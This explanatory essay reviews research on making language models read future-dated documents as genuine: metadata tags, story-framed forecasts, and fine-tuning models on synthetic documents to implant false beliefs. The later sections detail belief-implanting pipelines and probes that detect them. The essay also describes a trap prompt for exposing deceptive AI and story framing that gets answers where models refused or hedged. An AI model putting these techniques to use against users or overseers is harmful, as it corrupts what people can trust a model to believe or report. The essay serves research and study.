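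Supporting documents written by a chat model, such as bland reviews, could lead a model to judge the whole prompt machine-written. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 the heading "The future of AI". When they asked for the author straight after the heading, the model guessed "Sophia", but when it wrote the article, it produced a bland piece about lost jobs and misuse that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." Its own prose seems to have shifted its estimate of who was writing, although its training as an assistant may have contributed. If a model recognises the text as its own, nothing outside the model constrains its prediction, because whatever it writes next is a correct prediction of what it would write next.

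Too much praise can also change who the model thinks wrote a document. Hubinger and colleagues compare an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990, which humans would have played, with one from 2022, which almost certainly involved a computer. By the same reasoning, if every reviewer calls the battery paper the best of the century, the model may attribute it to an AI. The model would still treat the paper as genuine, but the user may have wanted a human author.

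### Signed endorsements

A *digital signature* is a number that someone computes from a document using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest including testimonials, signed this way by alignment researchers, that the textbook contains a valid solution. A forger can't feasibly produce these signatures without the researchers' secret keys, so in principle they are the strongest clue available.

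The user can't produce a genuine signature, because no researcher has signed a statement about a textbook that doesn't exist. The user has to make one up. A model that could check the signature would find it invalid and know that the document is a forgery, while a model that can't check it has only a string of characters that anyone could type.

Signatures would help if the model could receive the result of a signature check as an observation separate from the text. Hubinger and colleagues describe something similar for images, where a second AI reports that a picture contains a dog and the predictor conditions on that report instead of on a picture that might contain errors. An ordinary prompt has no such separate channel.

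### How much detail to include

Adding all these observations seems to conflict with Jermyn's advice to say as little as possible. *Conditioning Generative Models* bases that advice on three versions of a trap meant to make a deceptive AI reveal itself.

Each successive version of the prompt gives the simulated AI less to find suspicious. In the first, humanity has promised control of all its military hardware to any AI that passes a certain test. A simulated AI might well distrust an unconditional surrender. In the second, the leaders of one country promise their cooperation in return for help in destroying another, and the prompt gives no reason for the quarrel. In the third, the AI is told only that there are opportunities that harm people and benefit the AI.

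Yet the same post contains the textbook from the year 4000, with its long invented history. Jermyn accepts the detail there because a world that has solved alignment is hard to describe without it. The ban on AI research also makes an AI author less likely, while the details of the surrender did not rule anything out.

Both cases fit the earlier rule that a detail is worth adding only if genuine documents contain it more often than invented ones. Precision alone doesn't make a report look invented. If a report states that a cell failed after 4,112 cycles, that exact number is very improbable, but it is about equally improbable in a real report and a fake one, so it isn't evidence for either. The details that make a report look invented are those a genuine writer would have no reason to mention.

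The following invented prompt has several of these:

> This is a REAL scientific paper from 2035, not fiction. Professor Ingrid Solberg, the world's greatest battery scientist, has finally beaten the ageing problem that plagued the batteries of the 2020s. Her revolutionary sodium-ion cell lasts 30,000 cycles. The secret of her success was

**Step 1: remove what a genuine paper wouldn't contain.** No journal prints "not fiction" above an article. Scientists don't call themselves the world's greatest, and authors writing in 2035 have little reason to explain that the 2020s are over. Without these, the prompt is close to the opening example:

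> **Sodium-ion cells that keep 90% of their capacity after 30,000 cycles at 45 °C**
>
> I. Solberg and T. Okafor
>
> Received 12 February 2035. Accepted 3 May 2035.
>
> *Abstract.* We report a sodium-ion cell that lasts. The gain comes from

This version is shorter and has fewer signs of invention, but it doesn't yet contain much that a forger would leave out.

**Step 2: add what a genuine paper has and an invented one usually lacks.** The text moves to the methods section, where results have to fit a schedule and things go wrong:

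> *Methods.* We cycled 48 cells at 45 °C, at two hours per cycle, from February 2028 to December 2034. Three cells failed early, after 4,112, 9,870 and 17,305 cycles. All three had leaking seals, and we left them out of the averages. A power cut in August 2031 stopped the test for nine days. The electrolyte was

The dates allow enough time for 30,000 cycles and the nine lost days. A laboratory has to report leaking seals and a power cut, but a novelist would rarely include them because they don't advance a story about a breakthrough. The prompt also stops where the authors must name a compound.

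**Step 3: let somebody else report it.** The new text comes from a different laboratory with mixed results, and replaces the article:

> **Comment on "Sodium-ion cells that keep 90% of their capacity after 30,000 cycles at 45 °C"**
>
> Received 14 January 2036.
>
> We built twelve cells to the published recipe. After 2,000 cycles ours kept 84% of their capacity, against 97% in the original work at the same point. We suspect water in our salt. For convenience we repeat the recipe here. The electrolyte was

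Running 2,000 cycles takes about five and a half months, which fits within the eight months since the article's acceptance. People who invent a battery breakthrough seldom also invent a rival who can't fully reproduce it. A careful forger could still do so, and the model may identify both the claim and the complaint as one person's invention.

Nobody has tested these versions. The redating test described earlier could measure what each step adds. Of the remaining details, the year probably does the most to make a model read the document as fiction. Someone who wants only the chemistry could drop the future dates and set the document in a counterfactual present.

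### When the model recognises a prompt

The opposite mistake is to supply so much evidence that the collection itself becomes improbable. An article, a tender, three archived copies and a stack of signed testimonials may answer every doubt, but they seldom appear together in one text unless someone is writing a prompt. The model can then treat the text as a test, as in the opening example, because it assigns a higher probability to someone having written a prompt than to the events having happened.

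A model that reaches this conclusion may predict how the prompt would go on. The methods section above might then continue like this:

> [name the electrolyte]. Be specific. Give the salt, the solvent and the concentration, and do not mention that this is hypothetical.

Replacing the prompt with *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples, doesn't avoid the problem. The user still has to ask the fine-tuned model something, and the model could continue the question instead of answering it. Even a model that faithfully predicts web pages might treat a collection of prompts as the most likely source of the text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence against that possibility or removing prompts from the training data, but a user can only add evidence.

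One way to make a prompt pass for a genuine record is to filter drafts with a *discriminator*, a second model trained to distinguish real documents from prompts. The user would write many versions and keep only those the discriminator classifies as real. This works only if the discriminator is at least as good at detecting prompts as the main model. A weaker one would pass versions with flaws that only the main model detects.

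Another way is to leave out anything nobody can forge today, such as a complete camera frame from the future, though the omission can also reveal that the prompt is fabricated.

Hubinger and colleagues expect concealment to fail because the world contains many things that are easier to check than to produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. For example, multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes a few seconds on paper, but finding the factors of 3,233 takes longer. The user could leave the factors of RSA-2048 out of the prompt, but it is hard to be confident that nothing else in the prompt is easier to check than to produce.

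The battery article has the same problem. If the user makes it more convincing by adding invented voltage curves presented as measurements, those curves may be wrong, because real ones depend on the electrolyte, which the user doesn't know. A model with more knowledge of batteries than the user might detect that no electrolyte could produce them. Invented data is therefore less likely to work on a stronger model, even though that model's answer would be more useful.

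Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what a genuine document would contain. A model that only continues prompts is almost useless, so AI companies have a commercial reason to solve this problem anyway.

For a chat model, this suggests making the request openly. The user can paste the methods section and write: "Continue this 2035 article as its authors would. Choose the electrolyte that you think most likely to give these results." The second sentence makes clear that the user wants the model's best estimate, which the ARC title did not. Jeripity Venkata's results give some support to this approach, because chat models almost always followed a false sentence in a document when instructed to use only that document. A base model has no separate place for instructions, so it would treat these sentences as part of the text it is continuing.

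### Forecasts inside a story

Some researchers have deliberately used fiction to ask models about events after their training data ends. For *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization* (2024), Pham and Cunningham questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 about events of 2022. Both models' training data ended in September 2021. Research assistants asked each model each question 100 times directly and 100 times by requesting a story set in the future in which a character reports what has happened.

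For the 2022 Academy Awards, the direct version listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story version asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony while the presenter reads the same names and announces the winner. The table shows how many of the 100 answers named the actual winner.

| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
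|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor, Troy Kotsur | 1 | 2 | 25 | 100 |
| Best actor, Will Smith | 17 | 80 | 19 | 97 |
| Supporting actress, Ariana DeBose | 34 | 73 | 35 | 99 |
| Best actress, Jessica Chastain | 0 | 0 | 13 | 42 |
| Best picture, *CODA* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

To check whether the training data contained later information, the researchers also asked the models for winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in the 2022 US college basketball tournament. The models never got these right.

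Much of the gap comes from direct questions that GPT-4 didn't answer with a single name. When asked directly about best actor, it made no prediction 48 times and gave several names 26 times. It named one person in the other 26 answers, and 19 of those (73%) named Smith. A presenter on a stage has to announce somebody, so the story removed the option of not answering, much as "The electrolyte was" does. This explains less of the gap for best actress. GPT-4 named one person in 59 direct answers and was right in 13 of them (22%), compared with 42% in the story.

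The sample is also effectively small, because the 500 answers cover only five awards and so only five outcomes. Nobody could have been certain of Kotsur's win from the evidence available in September 2021, but GPT-4's stories named him every time. GPT-3.5's stories named J. K. Simmons, who lost, nearly as consistently (83 times).

The researchers then asked for monthly inflation and unemployment figures, and both models refused every direct request. In a scene where an unnamed economist lectures to students, GPT-4's inflation figures were mostly wrong. The answers improved when Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, gave the figures in a speech, so naming a credible source helped even inside a story. The unemployment figures in the speech closely followed the real decline, but the inflation figures were closer to what American consumers expected in a University of Michigan survey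 than to actual inflation.

Making a document more realistic doesn't guarantee that the model will predict its contents better. The researchers also told GPT-4 in the prompt that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that Western countries were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. A real speech from October 2022 could easily have mentioned both, but adding them made the model's inflation forecasts lower and less accurate.

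In May 2024, Pham and Cunningham repeated the experiment with newer versions of the models. GPT-4's training data now ran to December 2023 and included the results. Asked directly for the likeliest best picture, it named *CODA* in 2% of trials, but its stories named *CODA* every time. The direct prompt included a request to consider the "buzz around the nominees", which may have led the model to answer as if the ceremony were still to come. So a story can bring out a fact the model already has. This repeat couldn't test forecasting, because the events now came before the model's training cutoff.

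*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports a much larger test. Twelve models answered 334 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events between July and September 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each model received the same news summaries with both kinds of prompt. The story version asked for a film script of under 150 words, set the day after the outcome was known, in which the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock state the probability their models gave.

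Lu scored the answers with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives results for six of the models, using the median of five forecasts for each question.

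| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

The story made 11 of the 12 models worse, and Qwen3-235B's improvement was well within the margin of error. On another 130 questions from late 2024, 10 of the 12 did worse with the story. GPT-4o, a later relative of the GPT-4 that Pham and Cunningham used, did not improve with the story on either set.

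Lu's comparison isn't entirely fair to stories, because the direct prompt guided the model through a long analysis while the script had to be short. But o3 and o3-pro, which reason at length before they answer, each did more than 0.06 worse with the script. The script also had to show experts who already know the outcome stating a probability from before it, and these two requirements conflict. Lu had to insist that the experts are never wrong, because otherwise some scripts had them discuss their failed forecast, which gave the user no information about the event.

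The results are consistent if the story helped in 2023 largely by getting answers from models that avoided direct forecasts. Lu's models almost always answered, so the story could add little. The newest model in that test dates from June 2025, and current models may behave differently.

A story is worth trying when a model refuses or hedges. If the prompt is a scene in which a chemist shows a visitor around her laboratory, the model may name a specific electrolyte, where a direct question would get a list of possibilities. The user can then ask the model, outside the story, how likely that electrolyte is to last 30,000 cycles.

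## Training models on dates and sources

A novelist or a prankster could have written anything a user types in a prompt. Developers have more control because they choose the training data. If they label every training document with its true date and source, the model can learn to rely on those labels, which web authors can't fake.

Hubinger and colleagues propose doing this with *metadata tags*, which are marked fields in the training text that give a document's date, web address or other source. In their preferred design, two reserved markers open and close the tag, the date and address come in random order, and the tag appears at a random point in the document.

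The tag's position is random. When it comes first, the model learns how text depends on its date and source. When it comes last, the model has to predict the tag from the text, so it learns to estimate when and where a document appeared. The order of the fields is random for a similar reason, since the model must sometimes predict the date from the address and sometimes the address from the date.

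### A prompt with a 2035 tag

Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2026 and every document in it has an accurate tag. A user could then put a tag above part of the battery article. In this example, the italic phrases stand for the reserved markers, and a real tag would give the site's full address:

> *Tag opens.* Date: 3 May 2035. Source: the website of *Nature Energy*. *Tag closes.*
>
> We cycled 48 cells at 45 °C, at two hours per cycle, from February 2028 to December 2034. The electrolyte was

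The date "3 May 2035" in a document's text could belong to a story, a forecast or a paper with a typing error. A novelist who publishes a story in 2026 can date it 2035, but the developers' software would still tag it 2026. If the tags are accurate, no invented document in the training data has a 2035 tag.

This raises the ceiling on how far a clue can favour the genuine reading. The ceiling is again 1/*m*, where *m* is now the share of invented 2035 documents that software wrongly tags 2035. The table again starts from odds of 1 to 10,000 and assumes that every genuine 2035 document has a correct tag.

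| Invented documents wrongly tagged 2035 | Likelihood ratio of the tag | Odds, genuine to invented | Probability genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The address helps in the same way. A parody can carry a journal's name, but its tag would give the address of the humour site or forum that published it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a tag with a future date and a reliable address would make a model more likely to give its best attempt at the real document.

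### Asking the model to fill in the tag

A user can also leave the tag out, give the model the article, and then type only the marker that opens a tag. The model's probabilities for the date and source show what kind of document it takes the article to be. For the six readings of the battery article, the most probable tags might be:

| Reading | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine record | 2035 | A scientific journal |
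| Story | 2026 | A fiction site |
| Present-day forecast | 2026 | A magazine |
| Parody | 1 April 2026 | A forum |
| Misdated article | 2025 | A scientific journal |
| Test item | 2026 | An exam site or a collection of prompts |

Unlike a model's answer to a direct question about authenticity, the probability it assigns to a date tag doesn't depend on the experimenter's wording. In the redating test, an experimenter could compare the probability of a 2035 tag under different headers.

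The tag gives only the model's estimate of where the text came from. A model could recognise the article as a prompt, fill in 2026 as the date, and still continue it like a genuine 2035 paper, so the experimenter should also check the continuation. Training the model as an assistant may also change the tags it predicts, which Hubinger and colleagues list as an open question.

They also suggest using tags to mark AI-written text in the training data. The tag a model fills in would then show whether it is predicting a human author or another AI.

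### How tags can fail

If a program takes date tags from the dates printed on pages, it would tag a story set in 2035 as a document from 2035, and the tag would be no more reliable than the text. The date on which the developers collected the page is safer because it can't be in the future. But a 2012 article collected in 2026 would have a 2026 tag, so the model would learn less about how writing changes over time. Developers could include both dates and label them separately.

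A model may also learn that people can invent tags when they write prompts. Hubinger and colleagues think false tags in prompts do no harm if the model has learned to predict only its training data, where every tag is true. But a model might instead learn to predict any text that resembles its training data, wherever it occurs. In 2026 every document with a 2035 tag is a prompt someone wrote, so for such a model the tag would be good evidence that the text is a prompt.

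For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit in advance to training only on genuine tags, and to make this as obvious to the model as they can. Publishing the labelling rules, so that they end up in the training data, might help. The commitment would also rule out writing 2035 articles and training on them to get the model used to 2035 tags. The model might learn from such training that 2035 tags belong to invented articles.

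Even if every document is labelled correctly, no tag in the training data is dated after the cutoff, so the earlier doubt about whether a model can predict past its cutoff applies to tags too.

### Models that researchers have trained with tags

Researchers have built several models that use tags, mostly to control the models' style or to train them on less data. They haven't measured whether a tag makes a model treat a document as genuine when it would otherwise read it as fiction.

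In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text that began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, a Reddit forum or a web address. Given the opening "A knife" and the code for a horror forum, the model wrote a story with a scream and a weeping spider. Given the same opening and the code for customer reviews, it wrote a review saying that the knife does its job well and rating it 4.0. These are only two printed samples, and neither concerns the future. Keskar and colleagues also report that users can specify a date by making up a new web address.

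CTRL always starts from a code, so it doesn't fill one in after reading a text. To find which part of the training data a text most resembles, Keskar and colleagues propose comparing how probable the text is under each code and applying Bayes' rule. The same comparison would work for the battery article. If the article were 10 bits more probable under a journal's address than under a fiction site's, that would favour the journal by a factor of about 1,000.

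Also in 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, introduced Grover, a model that writes news articles. Each training article had separate fields for its site, date, authors, headline and body. During training, these fields were randomly split into two groups, and the model predicted one group after the other. Grover can therefore fill in any missing field from the rest, much as Hubinger and colleagues later proposed. Zellers and colleagues used this to invent an author and write a more realistic headline for a fake article.

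*Defending Against Neural Fake News* trained Grover on news from December 2016 to March 2019 and tested it on articles from April 2019. The paper measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point. Supplying the domain, date, authors and headline lowered the perplexity of the article body by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the largest version reached 8.7. But the headline reveals much of an article's content, so this doesn't show that the date helped. The test also covers only one month, and news sites contain little fiction that a model could confuse with news.

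More recent work uses website addresses to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's site address above its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way needed 33% less data to match an ordinary model's average test score.

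The address also affected the model's answers afterwards. This table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly when a site's address came before each question, with no worked examples:

| Address above the question | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

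Gao and colleagues also made up a suitable web address for each of their tests, such as one for a quiz site that doesn't exist. These addresses raised the average score of the model trained with tags from 56.7 to 57.2, and that of an ordinary model from 55.7 to 55.8. This fits the idea that tags affect a model more if it was trained with them, though the gain is small and they trained each model only once.

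The invented addresses show that a model can use a tag it has never seen. This is mildly encouraging for a 2035 tag, but the quiz site's name contains familiar words that indicate the site's subject, while a new date gives the model much less information.

In early trials, training models to predict the tags slightly lowered test scores, so Gao and colleagues didn't do it. Their models therefore can't reliably fill in a tag, and a developer who cares mainly about test scores has a reason to make the same choice.

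Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained models to predict tags by placing the tags after the text. Each tag gave the document's web address, a score for its educational quality, or its topic and format. When the researchers added a tag's opening marker after a document, a model trained on detailed quality scores predicted the score very accurately. This is the most direct evidence that asking a model to fill in a tag works. But the tags held no dates, and a quality score doesn't show whether a text is fiction.

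Predicting detailed tags may also make models worse at other tasks. Models that learned a quality score from 3 to 5 did better on other tests than models that learned scores from 25 to 50. Fan and colleagues suspect that the second group's training focused too much on the scores. Predicting an exact date could have the same effect, so a tag with only the year may be safer.

Tags can also make a model worse at inferring where a text came from. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, tags at the start of the text improved results for long prompts but not for short ones. It attributes this to models trained with tags becoming worse at inferring the source from a little text. If a user gives such a model two sentences of the battery article with no tag, it may therefore guess their origin less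 accurately than a model trained without tags.

### Training in time order

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a model may train on a page from 2024 before one from 2011. Hubinger and colleagues suggest sorting the data by date, so that the model is always predicting text later than what it has already trained on. Predicting text from shortly after the training data ends would then be the same kind of task the model was trained on.

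Training on tagged documents in chronological order would also deal with the problem of unseen dates. After reading everything up to May 2026, a model would next read documents tagged June 2026, a date it had never seen, and all of them would be genuine. This would repeat with each new month of documents, so the model could learn that new dates are normal.

Developers can give the model many examples of predicting a short way ahead but very few of predicting a long way ahead. Sixteen years of data contain 192 one-month steps and only one complete nine-year jump, the distance to the battery article. Hubinger and colleagues think a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead could probably go much further by repeating the step, but they consider it less likely that it would handle long gaps in one jump.

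To repeat the step, the model would have to write the documents of 2027, read them as genuine, and use them to write those of 2028. If each year's text were 90% as accurate as the last, the text would be only 39% as accurate after nine years. The model might also recognise its own writing. As a partial remedy, Hubinger and colleagues propose letting a discriminator pick the most realistic predictions and fine-tuning the model on those. However, giving those predictions future tags would break the commitment to genuine tags.

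Some evidence indicates that a model's sense of the present depends on the order of its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year implied by a model's verb tenses shifted between stages of pretraining as the mix of data changed. This suggests that training on data in chronological order would keep a model's sense of the present close to the date of its newest data. The finding doesn't show that the model would accept a document from a later year.

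Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, trained models specifically to predict the text of later years. They used abstracts of research papers on language processing, with 37,816 from 2003 to 2019 for training and 5,529 from 2021 for the final test. Their models start from GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, and adjust the score of each word according to its use in previous years. With *s* for the score GPT-2 gives a word *w* and *B* for the adjustment, the probability of the word is:

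$$P(w) = \frac{e^{s_w + B_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v + B_v}}$$

Adding 0.7 to a word's score roughly doubles its odds. The word "pretrain", for example, became much more common after 2018, so a model that follows the trend would raise its score for later years. An early version of the model kept inserting fashionable terms where they made no sense, so Li and Flanigan added a component that sets how much the trend counts for each word.

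The final version had a perplexity of 19.8 on the 2021 abstracts, compared with 21.1 for the best GPT-2 model without the adjustment. Researchers who didn't know which model had written each abstract judged the proposed method to be new in 50% of the final version's abstracts and 25% of those by GPT-2 trained on all the earlier abstracts. "New" included methods that resembled recent research.

In this design the year affects the model through the scores and never appears in the prompt, so the model has no written date to treat as fictional. Every training text was a genuine abstract, which gave the model little reason to read it as fiction. The study therefore shows that a model can learn trends a year or two ahead, but not that it can be shifted from reading a document as fiction to reading it as genuine.

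### Removing evidence against the premise

Developers can also make a document more believable by removing training data that makes its premise seem implausible, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest. For the battery article, developers could remove every report of how quickly today's sodium-ion cells wear out, so that 30,000 cycles would no longer seem extraordinary.

Those same reports also explain why cells wear out, which the model needs to know to choose a good electrolyte. The more thoroughly the developers filter the data, the more useful knowledge they remove.

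The other risk is that the model learns to predict the filter. Suppose the developers remove every report of a cell that failed early. The model could learn that sodium-ion cells last a long time, as the developers want, or it could learn that cells often fail and that reports of those failures are missing from its data. In the second case, it would describe a success whatever electrolyte it named, because only successes get past the filter. Leftover traces of the removed reports, such as a paper that answers critics whose own articles are missing, would make the second case more likely.

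The simplest filter removes all text written after a certain date, as in the historical models. Some recent models apply the same filter to modern text to prevent *lookahead bias*, in which a model "forecasts" a past event it has already read about. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models whose training data ends in different years. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines models trained separately on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, the system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date. This led to up to 15% fewer errors caused by knowledge of later events.

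These projects aim to keep later knowledge out of their models and don't test how the models read later documents, but the models would suit such a test well. For a model trained only on text from 2013 and 2014, a real news report from 2019 is a future-dated document, so an experimenter could use it in place of the 1939 newspapers. Unlike the historical models, these models learned from modern web text, which mixes news with stories, forecasts and parodies about coming years.

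## Training models to believe a false account

Accurate tags help a model infer where a document came from. Developers can also change the model's beliefs so that they no longer contradict the document's premise. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they choose a claim, have an AI write thousands of varied documents that assume it, and train the model on them as if they were ordinary text. For the 2035 battery, these might be trade news, lecture notes and safety manuals from a world that already has the new cell.

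### From one claim to 40,000 documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adapted a pipeline that Anthropic researchers had published earlier that year.

1. Write a *universe context*, several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true. This settles questions that the bare claim leaves open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the text would have to say whether the year changes length.
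2. Have a model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type, write them, and revise each one once.
3. Put the same short marker at the top of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train a chat model to predict all this text, as in the training of a base model, but don't train it to predict the marker.

The main runs trained Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, with 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. Writing them cost about $80 per claim.

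The third step keeps the model from mentioning the claim where it isn't relevant. In one example, a model trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio brings it up when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. With the marker, the model learns the content but associates the large number of documents about it with the marker. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on fewer documents, or adding unrelated text, also weakens the traces of the claim in a model's activations.

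The advice for writing these documents differs from the advice for writing a prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that documents worked better when they agreed with the universe context and stated the claim directly, while realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none. Training on paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for questions about the claim's consequences.

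### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims of four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
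| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The seven-dimensional textbook would be egregious. The battery article belongs in the first row, or in the third if its result conflicts with known chemistry.

The researchers measured *depth of belief* in three ways. First, they tested whether a model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Second, they tested whether the belief survives a challenge, such as a four-turn debate with another AI or a warning that the model has just been trained on something false. Third, they tested whether the model's activations represent the claim as they represent true statements.

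The researchers compared fine-tuning with two methods that need less compute. One edited the facts directly in the model's weights and did poorly throughout. For the other, an AI wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the best.

Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models used the claims in tasks and estimates. When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the claim, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept it and often argued back, except on egregious claims. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B showed no consistent drop in belief when it reasoned for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

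A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that has to reason from first principles can fall back on the true account. This matters less to someone who wants the model to continue a document, such as a battery paper, because no one will question the model about its beliefs partway through. The first measure matters most for that purpose, and on it a good prompt did about as well as training on 40,000 documents. However, the prompts were instructions to a chat model, so the result may not hold for a base model given a header and an abstract.

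For the third measure, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that sort a model's activations into true and false. A probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claims as true after either prompting or fine-tuning. A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to find any signal separating the two. These probes detected most of the false claims but missed all the after-cutoff ones and three of the five from before the cutoff.

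One of the stricter probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like hypotheticals. That would be a sign inside the model that it reads them as fiction. The researchers also suspect a simpler cause, since their synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than web text does.

The success with after-cutoff claims may not carry over to the battery article, because those claims were unusually easy to believe. The researchers trained the model to believe that surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, hadn't happened, which it already found plausible before the training. A claim that something startling did happen would be a harder test.

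### Documents that admit they are false

A line in a prompt admitting that a document is fake would stop a model from reading it as genuine, but such a line has surprisingly little effect in training. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but barely affected belief in the others, even when a longer version listed which parts were false. The original Llama model learned from the documents even though it could recognise them as machine-written when asked.

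Training adjusts a model's weights to make each document more probable, without requiring the model to judge whether the document is genuine. So fine-tuning can largely avoid a problem that prompts face, which is having to make a document seem more likely to be genuine than fictional.

The one clear exception was a model trained on conversations in which a system prompt listed the false facts and told it to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed that prompt, the model no longer believed the facts. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Adding the same instruction to documents also weakened belief, but prevented it completely only for egregious claims. A developer who wants a model to believe in the battery should therefore avoid training it on conversations that ask it to imagine 2035.

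### One model for any fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to believe any fact a user puts in a tag.

They started from a bank of about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, and AI models wrote several hundred documents about each. Every training example began with one fact inside the tag, followed by a document that treated it as true. In one example, the tag said that the Juno spacecraft had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone in December 2026, and the document was an essay mourning the storm, which mentioned that textbooks now describe it in the past tense.

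The researchers also included true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Ordinary questions, with either no tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, taught the model to ignore the tag when it didn't matter.

The researchers then put new facts in the tag and asked the model questions. An answer passed only if the model used the fact as its own knowledge. It failed if the model referred to "the provided facts", even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the share of answers that passed rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts. Each tenfold increase in facts then added about 10 percentage points, bringing the share to 0.86 at 10,000 facts.

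These figures may be somewhat too high. An appendix gives about 0.54 after 100 facts for answers that didn't cite the prompt, and doesn't explain the difference. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the share was about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt, so the method may not work well on frontier models. For ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, by contrast, Slocum and colleagues found equal or stronger belief in larger models of the same family.

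### Why events after the cutoff are harder

Sutradhar and Roger compared the tag-trained model with 25 separate models, each fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about one fact. On questions about a fact's consequences, the tag-trained model came close to the separate models for egregious, subtle and before-cutoff facts. For facts dated after the cutoff, it fell short on every evaluation, even after further training. The researchers think this is because the model has no information about these events, so it attributes the fact to the text it was given.

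This reverses the pattern in *Believe It or Not*, where after-cutoff claims were the easiest to implant. When 10,000 documents teach a claim, the model's lack of earlier knowledge helps because nothing contradicts them. A tag gives the model only one sentence. If the tag says that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model can connect the claim to what it remembers about Apple, Gates and Seattle. It has no such background for a battery company founded in 2030, so it could only have learned of the company from the tag.

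Training sometimes works. Given the false news that Tom Hanks retired in February 2026 to run a pottery business, the model reasoned that it "remembered" the announcement and said he had no films coming up. That transcript comes from a sample of successes, so it doesn't show how often training works.

A 2035 premise also requires the model to change what it takes to be the current year. When asked how old Apple was, given the false founding date of 1995, the tag-trained model assumed the year was 2023 and answered 28. Nothing in the tag suggested a later year. But the study didn't test whether a later date in the tag would change the year the model assumes, and stating a year rarely changes a model's verb tenses.

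Some of these failures may not matter when a model is used to continue a document. A model that writes "according to the facts provided" in a chat has failed the test, but it might still continue a 2035 methods section without mentioning the source of its premise, because its training examples were documents preceded by a tag.

### Egregious facts and push-back

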